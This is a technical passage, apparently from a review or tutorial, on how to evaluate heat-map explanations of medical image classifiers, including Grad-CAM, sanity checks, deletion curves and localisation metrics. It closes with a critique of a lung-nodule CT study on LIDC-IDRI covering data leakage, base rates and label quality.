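Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer. Early layers have finer grids but respond to simple patterns such as edges, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became steadily worse at locating objects as they moved to earlier layers. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath, 2025) averages the maps from two late groups of layers, which is reasonable but makes the results hard to compare with maps from the last layer alone.

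Each heat map explains the classifier's score for one class, and the caption should name that class. Frees and colleagues say in one place that they used the correct label and in another that they used the predicted one. The two labels differ whenever the classifier is wrong. In those cases, a map for the correct label shows the evidence for the diagnosis the classifier missed, while a map for the predicted label shows what supported the mistake.

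Some networks have a single output, which scores malignancy. If such a network classifies a nodule as benign, its ordinary Grad-CAM map still shows the evidence for malignancy, which was too weak to change the classification. The developer has to reverse the sign of the gradients to see the evidence for "benign".

The heat map also depends on whether the calculation starts from the raw class score or the final probability. With several classes, a pixel can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others, so the raw score better shows which pixels support that class.

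Most software divides each map by its own maximum, so the hottest point is always 1. The map [[0, 0.01], [0, 0.005]] then looks identical to [[0, 1], [0, 0.5]], although its values are 100 times smaller. A healthy patient with a malignancy score near zero can still get a bright red spot. To compare patients, developers should use one scale for all the maps, or at least print each map's maximum beside it.

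**Colour.** Blue has at least three meanings in this literature. It marks evidence against the class in the LRP maps of tissue slides, little influence in most Grad-CAM overlays, and evidence for the class in the occlusion maps of Selvaraju and colleagues. A map of absolute values can't show whether a region counts for or against the class, whatever colours it uses.

To turn a heat map into an outline, developers keep only the values above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues used 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. If the values from the centre of a hot spot outwards are 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.1, a 20% threshold keeps three, a 15% threshold keeps four, and a 50% threshold would keep two. Developers can instead keep a fixed share of pixels, such as the hottest 5%, but then the marked area is the same size for every patient, however weak the response.

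These choices can affect a medical conclusion. In *Ultrasound Image Classification of Thyroid Nodules Based on Deep Learning* (2022), for example, Yang, Shi and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps, cut out the red areas and measured their shape. These areas had more irregular outlines for malignant nodules than for benign ones (p < 10⁻²⁶ for all three measures), and the researchers concluded that the shapes help with diagnosis.

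However, their network is a ResNet-18 with 224-pixel images, so its last feature maps have only 7 by 7 values. The edge of a red area is a contour line through that enlarged grid, so its position depends on which shades count as red, and it doesn't trace the edge of the nodule. The network may well respond differently to the two groups, but an irregular red area is not evidence of a spiky nodule.

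A classifier that handles CT slices one at a time produces a separate map for each slice. If the software scales each map separately, a scan of 300 slices can have 300 hottest points, most of them meaningless. A 3D classifier takes the whole scan and produces one map with one maximum. The formulas are the same except that they sum over three directions instead of two. The map's grid is usually coarse from slice to slice as well as within each slice. Occlusion is much slower in 3D. If the covering patch needs 13 positions in each direction, a flat image takes 13² = 169 runs and a volume takes 13³ = 2,197.

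### What the number at a pixel means

The table gives the meaning of a value before any scaling. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the classifier.

| Method | Value at a pixel | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Part of the class score that comes from this grid position | One forward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the feature maps here, or zero if negative | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
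| Input gradients | Change in the score per small change in brightness | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel's share of the difference from the baseline's output | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LRP | Pixel's share of the score under the chosen rules | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when a square covers this place | One forward pass per position |
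| SHAP | Region's average effect over all orders of revealing the regions | Up to 2^M forward passes, fewer with sampling |

After the usual scaling, a heat map value of 0.8 means 80% of that map's own maximum, not an 80% probability of disease. Neighbouring pixels may not have separate measurements. A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map has 196 values, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels spreads each value over about 256 pixels. This loss of detail matters most for small nodules. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a map reflects what the network used, or coincides with the lesion.

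A heat map also shows a location but not which property of the tissue mattered there. If a nodule is hot, the network may be responding to its spiky edge, its size or the calcium inside it, but it could equally be responding to scanner noise in the same pixels. In the photoacoustic study, a 3 by 3 mm patch was enough to identify the machine almost perfectly, so a shortcut can lie entirely within the outline of a lesion.

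## Checking the heat map against the model and against the nodule

A heat map is faithful if it reflects what the network used, and its localisation is good if the heat lies on the lesion. A map can have either property without the other. If a network detects a collapsed lung by recognising the chest drain, a faithful map highlights the drain rather than the lung. An edge detector may trace a nodule neatly even though it does not use the network.

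### Scrambling the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If its heat map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't reflect anything that came from training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Draw the heat map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and draw the map again for the same class.
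3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on back to the input, until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a variant, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact, which shows which layers a map depends on.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as random weights replaced the network's trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which works like input gradients but discards negative values at each step of the backward pass, failed. Discarding those values gives crisp, attractive maps, but the maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

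After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of a network's layers, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. But the signs of the map's values had changed so much that their correlation with the original map was already close to zero, a change that would not be visible in a map without signs.

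A second test shuffles the labels instead of the weights. The developer trains a copy of the network on the shuffled labels until it has memorised them (over 95% accuracy on the training images), then compares the copy's maps with those of the properly trained network. If a CT scan's map looks the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map shows nothing about the link between the scan and the disease. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed in this test too, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

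### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) scrambled the weights of networks trained on two public chest X-ray collections, one for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863). They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no common structure. A heat-map method passed if its map from the fully scrambled network resembled the original map less than the maps of two random X-rays resembled each other.

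They also tested repeatability by training the same network design twice from different random starting points and comparing the two networks' maps. The pass mark for this test was an SSIM of 0.5.

| Method | Scrambling, pneumothorax | Scrambling, pneumonia | Repeatability, pneumothorax | Repeatability, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
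| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Five methods failed the scrambling test on pneumothorax, and two failed it on pneumonia. Guided Grad-CAM passed every test in this table but located the disease no better than a fixed average outline did, so all eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria.

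XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients values over whole regions, produced the most repeatable maps (SSIM 0.64 and 0.84) and also located the disease best, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections. A map can therefore be repeatable and locate the disease well while depending too little on what the network learned.

Poor repeatability is harder to interpret, because two networks with the same accuracy may use different features, and then their maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree, but a doctor would still have reason to worry if the explanation changed each time the developer retrained the classifier. A related check adds faint noise to the image without changing the network. For one X-ray in *When Explanations Lie*, the prediction stayed the same, but the input-gradient maps of the noisy copies had an average correlation of only 0.74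 with the original map. For Integrated Gradients, the average was 0.86.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo's test and passed Arun's, while input gradients passed Adebayo's and failed Arun's on pneumothorax. The two groups used different images and pass marks, and critics have found more fundamental reasons for such conflicting results.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score. For two maps A and B, the SSIM of a patch contains the factor

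(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of random speckle have a covariance of about zero, so the whole factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. A method that produced fresh noise every time would pass. Input gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

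Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling a model's layers should not completely change a faithful map. Scrambling starts at the output, so the early layers keep their training until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, the later layers can't respond to it, and a faithful map should show no heat there before or after the later layers are scrambled. Some networks also have connections that carry information past a scrambled layer. When the researchers scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

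Their experiments support this. They blurred parts of photographs and recorded how the model's output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP matched those changes much better than input gradients or Integrated Gradients did, even though the scrambling test had ranked guided backpropagation below those two.

The choice of images also affects the test's result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a single digit on a black background contains nothing else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit. They designed tasks in which only part of the picture determined the right answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network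 and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for these checks. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids similarity measures.

The test is still worth running on one's own classifier, since it takes little time and a map that never changes is useless for finding out what the network learned. But passing it doesn't show that a map reflects how the network makes decisions, because random noise would pass too. Developers sometimes suggest otherwise. Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, scrambled their network's weights to verify that its Grad-CAM maps "faithfully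 reflect the model's decision-making process".

### Deleting the hottest pixels

A deletion curve tests faithfulness more directly. The developer removes pixels from the image in order of heat, hottest first, and records the class score along the way. If D(t) is the score after removing a share t of the pixels, the usual summary is the area under the curve:

area = ∫₀¹ D(t) dt.

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after a quarter of the pixels are removed, and stays at 0.1 from the halfway point on, the area under the curve is 0.25. If removing pixels in another map's order gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% removed, the area is 0.55. The first map is better because it ranks the pixels that matter higher. An insertion curve instead adds pixels to a blank image, hottest first, and a larger area is better.

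Like occlusion, deletion creates unrealistic images. For one X-ray of a child with pneumonia, the tutorial *When Explanations Lie* gives a deletion area of 0.59 for the occlusion map and between 0.990 and 0.999 for input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. An area of 0.99 is possible only if the network still predicted pneumonia when nearly the whole image was grey, so those four results may depend more on how the network treats grey images than on the maps. The occlusion map also had an unfair advantage, because the tutorial used the same shade of grey to make it and to test it.

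Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, blanked out the hottest 20% of pixels in colonoscopy images and checked whether the score for polyps (growths on the bowel wall) fell. Deleting a random 20% also lowered the score. A fall is therefore evidence for a map only if it is clearly larger than the fall from random deletion. Random patches similar in shape to the hot regions make a fairer comparison than scattered pixels.

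### Measuring overlap with the lesion

To test whether a heat map locates the lesion, developers need images on which an expert has outlined it. Let L be the set of pixels inside the outline, H_i the heat at pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, and B the set of pixels whose heat is above a chosen threshold.

- **IoU** = |B ∩ L| / |B ∪ L|. It rewards a hot area with the same size, shape and position as the lesion.
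- **Hit rate** is the share of images in which the hottest pixel lies in L. It rewards pointing at the right place and ignores the rest of the map.
- **Mean heat inside the outline** = (1/|L|) Σ_L H_i. It rewards covering the lesion and doesn't penalise heat elsewhere.
- **Share of heat inside the outline** = Σ_L H_i / Σ H_i, where the lower sum covers the whole image. It rewards concentration, and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses it to penalise diffuse maps.
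- **Pixel correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the heat map and a picture with 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. It rewards a map that is hot inside and cold outside.

Some papers report the Dice score instead of IoU. For a single image, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is always at least as high as IoU.

The measures can disagree sharply. Take an image of 100 pixels with a lesion of 4, and three maps in which every pixel is either fully hot or cold:

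| Map | IoU | Mean heat inside | Share of heat inside | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hot | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | Undefined |
| One hot pixel, inside the lesion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.49 |
| A hot block of 16 pixels that covers the lesion | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

A map that is red everywhere gets the highest possible score for mean heat inside the outline, so that measure means little by itself. IoU gives the same score to a map that is far too small and one that is far too large. Only the map with a single hot pixel is certain to score a hit, because in the others many pixels tie for hottest and the result depends on which one the software picks.

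### How heat maps compare with radiologists

Radiologists outline the same finding differently, so a perfect score is not a fair target for a heat map. To allow for this, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, used two groups of radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how well a human expert matches the reference.

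The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (which weights the gradients differently), Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT. All seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best, so the detailed comparison uses that combination and includes only images in which the network correctly detected the finding.

| | IoU, relative to radiologists | Hit rate, relative to radiologists |
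|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 26.6% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesions | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |

Lung lesions, the finding closest to a nodule, had the largest gap on both measures. The gaps are relative, so if the radiologists had an IoU of 0.5, a 76.2% lower score would be about 0.12. Lung lesions were also among the rarest findings, so the figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 35% to 92% for the gap in hit rate.

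The maps generally scored lower on small lesions and complicated shapes. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUROC 0.969), but the maps' IoU for them was 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists. Radiologists may disagree about where such an area ends, which would lower their scores. The radiologists' highest average IoU, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

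Heat maps averaged over several trained versions of the network had a higher IoU than maps from a single version for all ten findings, and a higher hit rate for six.

#### A fixed outline as the baseline

Arun and colleagues used an easier standard, which most methods still failed to meet. They averaged all the disease outlines in their training and validation data and used this average as the "heat map" for every test patient. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline) against recall (the share of the outline that is highlighted) at every possible threshold.

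| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heat-map methods | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the heat map methods tested, only XRAI beat the average outline at locating disease. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from a network with random weights located the disease better than maps from the trained network. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the lungs, so a map can score fairly well without any information about the patient. Every localisation score therefore needs a baseline that ignores the image, such as an average outline or a spot in the centre.

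#### Mammograms and more recent results

In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) collected mammograms from three hospitals for 2,992 women, half of whom had confirmed breast cancer. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers. On the 748 women in the test set, the classifier was right 80% of the time and caught 69% of the cancers. The hit rate was 41% for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++, even though a point up to 15 pixels outside the box still counted as a hit.

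Restricting the test to cancers the classifier caught raised these rates by at most one percentage point. If the maps showed what the classifier had used, and it had used the tumour, the rates should have been clearly higher for cancers it caught than for those it missed.

Newer studies report anything from almost no overlap to excellent agreement. The table below covers studies of retinal damage from diabetes (*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, 2026), tissue slides (*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*), brain tumours (*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, 2026), mammograms (*LENS*), and lung CT (*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*).

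| Images | Map | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 12% |
| Tissue slides | Grad-CAM | 0.08 | Not given |
| Brain MRI | Grad-CAM | 0.16 | Not given |
| Brain MRI | Grad-CAM++ | 0.26 | Not given |
| Mammograms | Built into the network | 0.25 | 73% |
| Lung CT | Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 91% |

No method is best everywhere, and Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on brain tumours but had a lower hit rate on Cerekci's mammograms. *LENS* has the more interesting mammogram result because its map comes from a part of the network designed to pick out suspicious areas, although the network trained without any outlines. The map's hit rate was 86.5% when the classification was correct and 36.5% when it was wrong. One would expect this difference if the network relied on the areas it marked, but it could also arise because some cancers are easier both to classify and to locate.

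The tissue-slide paper calls an IoU of 0.08 "partial but clinically relevant localization" and presents its heat maps as evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on artefacts. The score is too low to support that conclusion. It doesn't show that the classifier relies on artefacts either, because a coarse map can score this badly even when its heat is in the right place.

### A 10 mm nodule on a 7-by-7 grid

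For a small nodule, the grid of the heat map puts a limit on the score. A CT slice usually has 512 by 512 pixels, each about 0.7 mm wide, and many classifiers shrink it to 224 by 224. A nodule 10 mm across then has a diameter of

(10 / 0.7) × (224 / 512) ≈ 6 pixels.

*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) uses a standard ResNet's 7-by-7 grid to explain children's chest X-rays. For an image 224 pixels wide, each value in the grid covers a square 224 / 7 = 32 pixels wide.

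Suppose the nodule lies entirely within one square and the map lights up exactly that square. No map on this grid could do better. The nodule covers about 31 pixels and the square 1,024, so

IoU = 31 / 1,024 ≈ 0.03.

For two areas a and b, with a inside b, in an image of N pixels, the pixel correlation is

√[a(N − b) / (b(N − a))].

With a = 31, b = 1,024 and N = 50,176, this gives about 0.17. Both scores are low enough to suggest that the map failed, although it highlights the correct square out of 49.

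The hit rate is also low, because the usual way of enlarging a map puts its hottest point at the centre of a square. A nodule at a random position has a 31 / 1,024 probability of covering a square's centre, so the hit rate would be about 3% even if the hottest square were always the right one. Accepting points up to 15 pixels from the nodule would raise it to about 90%, so hit rates measured with different tolerances are not comparable.

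Real maps fade out gradually from the hot square, so the IoU also depends on the threshold. If the nodule lies at the centre of the only hot square, the IoU is about 0.02 when the developer keeps everything above 20% of the maximum, and about 0.35 at 80%. If the nodule lies near the square's edge, the region kept at 80% misses it completely. A developer should therefore set the threshold on validation images, before looking at the test results.

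Given these figures, the lung CT study's average IoU of 0.72 is hard to explain if its nodules were small. Perhaps most of its lesions were much larger, or the researchers cropped the images or used finer maps. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly under 3 mm across or faint.

Developers can get around the limit in several ways. A 14-by-14 grid raises the best IoU for the 10 mm nodule to 0.12. Cropping helps more. If the classifier receives a square 64 original pixels (45 mm) wide around the nodule, enlarged to 224 pixels, the nodule is 50 pixels wide and spans more than one square of the 7-by-7 grid. Cropping also removes the rest of the image, including some possible shortcuts, so the result is a different classifier that needs its own tests. A developer who wants to keep the whole image can instead ask which broad region the network relied on. The children's X-ray study divides each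 map into six lung zones, and a 7-by-7 map may well be fine enough to show which zone the network used.

### When the heat misses the lesion

Saporta and colleagues describe three situations that produce the same poor localisation score:

- The network relies on something other than the lesion, and the map shows this correctly.
- The network relies on the lesion, but the map puts the heat elsewhere.
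- The network relies on something else, and the map is wrong about that too.

Heat maps are meant to reveal the first situation. Saporta and colleagues call the second the "nightmare scenario", because a developer may throw away a good classifier. The score can't distinguish the three situations. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, an expert's outline shows where the lesion is, not what evidence the network used, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the surrounding tissue gets a low score. That tissue may be medically relevant, as emphysema is for lung cancer.

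The colonoscopy study shows how much the result can depend on the kind of map. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco drew five kinds of map for each of 172 polyp images that one classifier had scored at 0.90 or higher. The table shows how often the hottest point lay outside the polyp.

| Map | Hottest point outside the polyp |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% |
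| HiResCAM | 5.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% |

The network and the images were the same in every row, so the differences come only from the mapping method. A developer might have rejected the classifier after seeing only the Grad-CAM maps, but trusted it after seeing only the HiResCAM maps. It is odd that these two methods differed, because the standard version of this network has the simple ending that makes their maps identical at the last layer. The maps may have come from a slightly earlier layer.

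Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings somewhat better when the network was more confident, and suggested that the maps might be safer to use in such cases. But in the colonoscopy images, half of the Grad-CAM maps pointed outside the polyp even when the network's score was above 0.90.

The good result for Eigen-CAM doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, so its map is the same whichever diagnosis it is meant to explain. This classifier may have used dye as a shortcut. Nearly all the polyps in its training data were ones that doctors had lifted and stained with dye before removal. On test images it caught 98% of dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a removal.

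A heat map can thus localise well even when the classifier is doubtful. It can also localise poorly when the classifier is accurate. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) found high accuracy but poor Grad-CAM localisation of tumours, and rightly does not conclude that the network was using something other than the tumour.

A developer can check whether to trust a heat map method on a particular network by testing it where they already know what the network relies on. *When Explanations Lie* did this by adding a bright square to one corner of every pneumonia X-ray and to the opposite corner of every normal one. The trained network classified every marked test image correctly but only 67% of unmarked ones, so it relied on the squares. In one marked pneumonia image, covering the square lowered the network's probability of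 pneumonia from almost 100% to 40%. Occlusion put almost all its heat on that square, Integrated Gradients put 57% there and Grad-CAM put 2%, so someone with only the Grad-CAM map would have had no reason to suspect the corner.

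## A worked case: lung nodules on CT

Ashames, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?*, examined leakage and heat maps in one experiment. They trained three networks to tell benign from malignant lung nodules, once with an image-level split and once with a patient-level split, then tested them all on 16 additional patients. They concluded that a patient-level split gives a trustworthy measure of accuracy and makes the network focus more on the nodule. Their numbers support the first claim much better than the second.

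### What "malignant" means in LIDC-IDRI

The images came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) looked at 53 papers on classifying nodules as benign or malignant and found that 40 had used the collection.

*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes how four radiologists read each scan. They first worked alone, then saw one another's marks without names and gave a final opinion. They didn't have to agree. Of the 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one radiologist marked, only 928 were marked by all four.

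The radiologists rated how likely each of these nodules was to be malignant, from 1 (most likely benign) to 5 (most likely malignant). They had no clinical information and assumed that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. Researchers can't correct for strict or lenient raters, because The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the collection, warns that the first reader in one file may not be the first reader in another.

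Few patients have a confirmed diagnosis. *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification* reports diagnostic data for 157 patients, and some of those diagnoses are based on two years without nodule growth instead of a biopsy. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) could use only 77 cancer cases confirmed by biopsy or surgery and 36 non-cancer cases. The archive can't obtain more diagnoses because the project has ended.

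A classifier trained on LIDC-IDRI therefore mostly learns to predict radiologists' ratings. Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained a network on these ratings and tested it on 180 solid nodules with biopsy results, half of them malignant. Its accuracy was 61%. The reported rates imply that it labeled 88 of the 90 malignant nodules correctly, but only 21 of the 90 benign ones.

These nodules were probably harder to classify than average, since doctors seldom biopsy a nodule that looks harmless. A network trained on the biopsied nodules also reached only 62% in cross-validation. But it made mistakes about equally often in both groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the LIDC-trained network called nearly everything malignant.

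Ashames and colleagues used the same labels for both splits, so the labels don't undermine the comparison. But "accuracy" in their paper means agreement with radiologists, not with pathology.

### How the choice of nodules changes the result

Because radiologists disagree, researchers combine their ratings and usually discard the uncertain nodules. Ashames and colleagues kept nodules that at least three radiologists had rated, with a mean rating of at most 1.5 (benign) or at least 3.5 (malignant). This left 63 benign and 98 malignant nodules. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* also requires three ratings but uses the median, which must be at most 2 or at least 4.

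Even the choice between mean and median can change which nodules are included. Ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 3 have a median of 3, which usually counts as uncertain, so the nodule is excluded. Their mean is 2.75, so a researcher who calls everything below 3 benign would keep the nodule and label it benign.

Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection*, compared seven papers on LIDC-IDRI and found that each used a different selection of nodules, ranging from 664 to 4,252. The largest number exceeds the 2,669 nodules in the collection, presumably because that paper counted each radiologist's annotation separately. The papers reported accuracies from 84% to 93.5%, but their baselines differ, since always answering "benign" would score 52% on one selection and 76% on another.

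Baltatzis and colleagues then ran the same methods on two selections. They compared a small network and a more elaborate published network, Local-Global, with a simple rule that calls a nodule malignant if its diameter exceeds a threshold. They also tried adding altered copies of the images, and blurring the networks' feature maps early in training. The table gives the accuracy.

| Method | Median ratings (442 benign, 406 malignant) | Mean ratings (559 benign, 451 malignant) |
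|---|---|---|
| Diameter threshold | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Small network | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| Small network, added copies | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Small network, added copies and blurring | 90.9% | 82.4% |
| Local-Global, added copies and blurring | 90.9% | 81.9% |

Each refinement of the small network seems to help on the first selection, but on the second no network beats the diameter threshold by more than a point. Someone who had tested only the first selection could have published the blurring method as an advance. Different people also prepared the two selections, so the choice of mean or median may not explain the whole difference in results.

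Baltatzis and colleagues also trained a network only to estimate diameter and applied a threshold to its output. It scored 84.4% and 81.6%, close to the scores of the small network trained on malignancy. Much of what a nodule classifier learns may therefore be size. Size is a real sign of malignancy, but a radiologist can measure it without a neural network, and a heat map centred on the nodule would look the same whether the classifier relied on size or on other features of the nodule.

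Discarding uncertain nodules also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where those are the nodules on which a doctor would most want help. *From Slices to Volumes* (Nazarov, Gharib and Zazoul, 2026) kept them as a third class, which made up 1,226 of the 2,654 nodules. The researchers split the data by patient and trained networks on one slice, five slices or a 3D volume. The macro-F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the classes) was between 0.54 and 0.65 with three classes, and between 0.76 and 0.87 after they removed the uncertain nodules. Two classes are easier to tell apart than three in any case, so the gap doesn't come only from the difficulty of the uncertain nodules.

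This complicates an argument by Ashames and colleagues. They note that nodule studies that split their data by image reported accuracies of roughly 84% to 98%, while those that split by patient reported about 75% to 90%, and they suggest leakage as the reason. Leakage probably contributes, but the studies also used different nodules and even different collections. Their own experiment is better evidence because both splits use the same nodules.

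### Accuracy on 16 new patients

The 161 nodules appeared in 303 benign and 919 malignant slices. Ashames and colleagues added four slightly rotated copies of each slice, for a total of 6,110 images, and only then divided the data, so the image-level split also put copies of the same slice on both sides. That split had 3,909 training images, 1,651 validation images and 550 test images. (The paper describes the test share as 30%, but 550 of 6,110 is 9%.)

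They trained each network for 50 and for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. A radiologist chose the 16 additional patients to represent a variety of nodules. Nine had malignant nodules (93 images) and seven had benign ones (34 images). The table gives the accuracy.

| Network and epochs | Image-level split, test set | Image-level split, new patients | Patient-level split, test set | Patient-level split, new patients |
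|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 50 | 98.4% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| MobileNetV2, 200 | 98.6% | 66.9% | 70.8% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNetB0, 50 | 98.7% | 43.3% | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| EfficientNetB0, 200 | 98.7% | 42.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| VGG16, 50 | 99.1% | 37.0% | 68.8% | 64.3% |
| VGG16, 200 | 98.7% | 37.0% | 72.2% | 69.3% |

Accuracy fell by 24 to 62 percentage points on new patients with an image-level split, but by less than 5 with a patient-level split. The image-level split therefore badly inflated the test score, as in the brain scan experiments. Sixteen patients is a small sample, but the large drops appeared in every row and in the direction expected from the other studies, so they are hard to attribute to chance.

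It is much less clear that the patient-split networks learned anything about nodules. Ashames and colleagues don't compare their results with a constant answer, but their image counts are enough to do so. A program that always answers "malignant" would score

93 / 127 = 73.2%

on the new patients. That is higher than all six patient-split results. The only network to beat it was MobileNetV2 trained for 50 epochs with the image-level split, which got 94 images right instead of 93.

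Ashames and colleagues stress that the patient-split networks kept their accuracy on new patients. About 75% of the original slices are malignant, so a classifier that always answered "malignant" would also keep its accuracy, scoring around 75% on a test set with the same mix and 73% on the new patients.

An accuracy below the base rate doesn't prove that a network learned nothing, however. The best patient-split result corresponds to about 91 correct images out of 127. These two ways of getting 91 right have very different meanings:

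| Malignant images caught | Benign images cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 91 of 93 | 0 of 34 | 49% |
| 57 of 93 | 34 of 34 | 81% |

The first network would be useless and the second fairly good. Sensitivity and specificity would show which is closer to the truth, but the paper reports only accuracy. The 37% for VGG16 is hard to interpret for the same reason, since that network may have classified most nodules from unfamiliar patients as benign.

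The margin of error is also wide. If the 127 images were independent, a score of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. But images of one patient tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case there are only 16 independent results, one per patient, and the margin is about 22 points. Differences of a few points between networks could therefore be due to chance, and so could the slightly higher score from always answering "malignant".

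Every image-split score on the new patients matches a whole number of correct images out of 127, but none of the patient-split scores does. For example, 71.5% would be 90.8 images. The patient-split scores may be averages over several runs, but the table doesn't report how much the runs varied.

The image-split EfficientNetB0 and VGG16 did far worse on new patients than the patient-split versions, but the two versions of MobileNetV2 did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that an image-level split always produces a worse classifier. An image-level split usually puts more patients in the training set, which should help if anything. But it certainly makes the test score unreliable, along with any decision that relies on leaky validation data.

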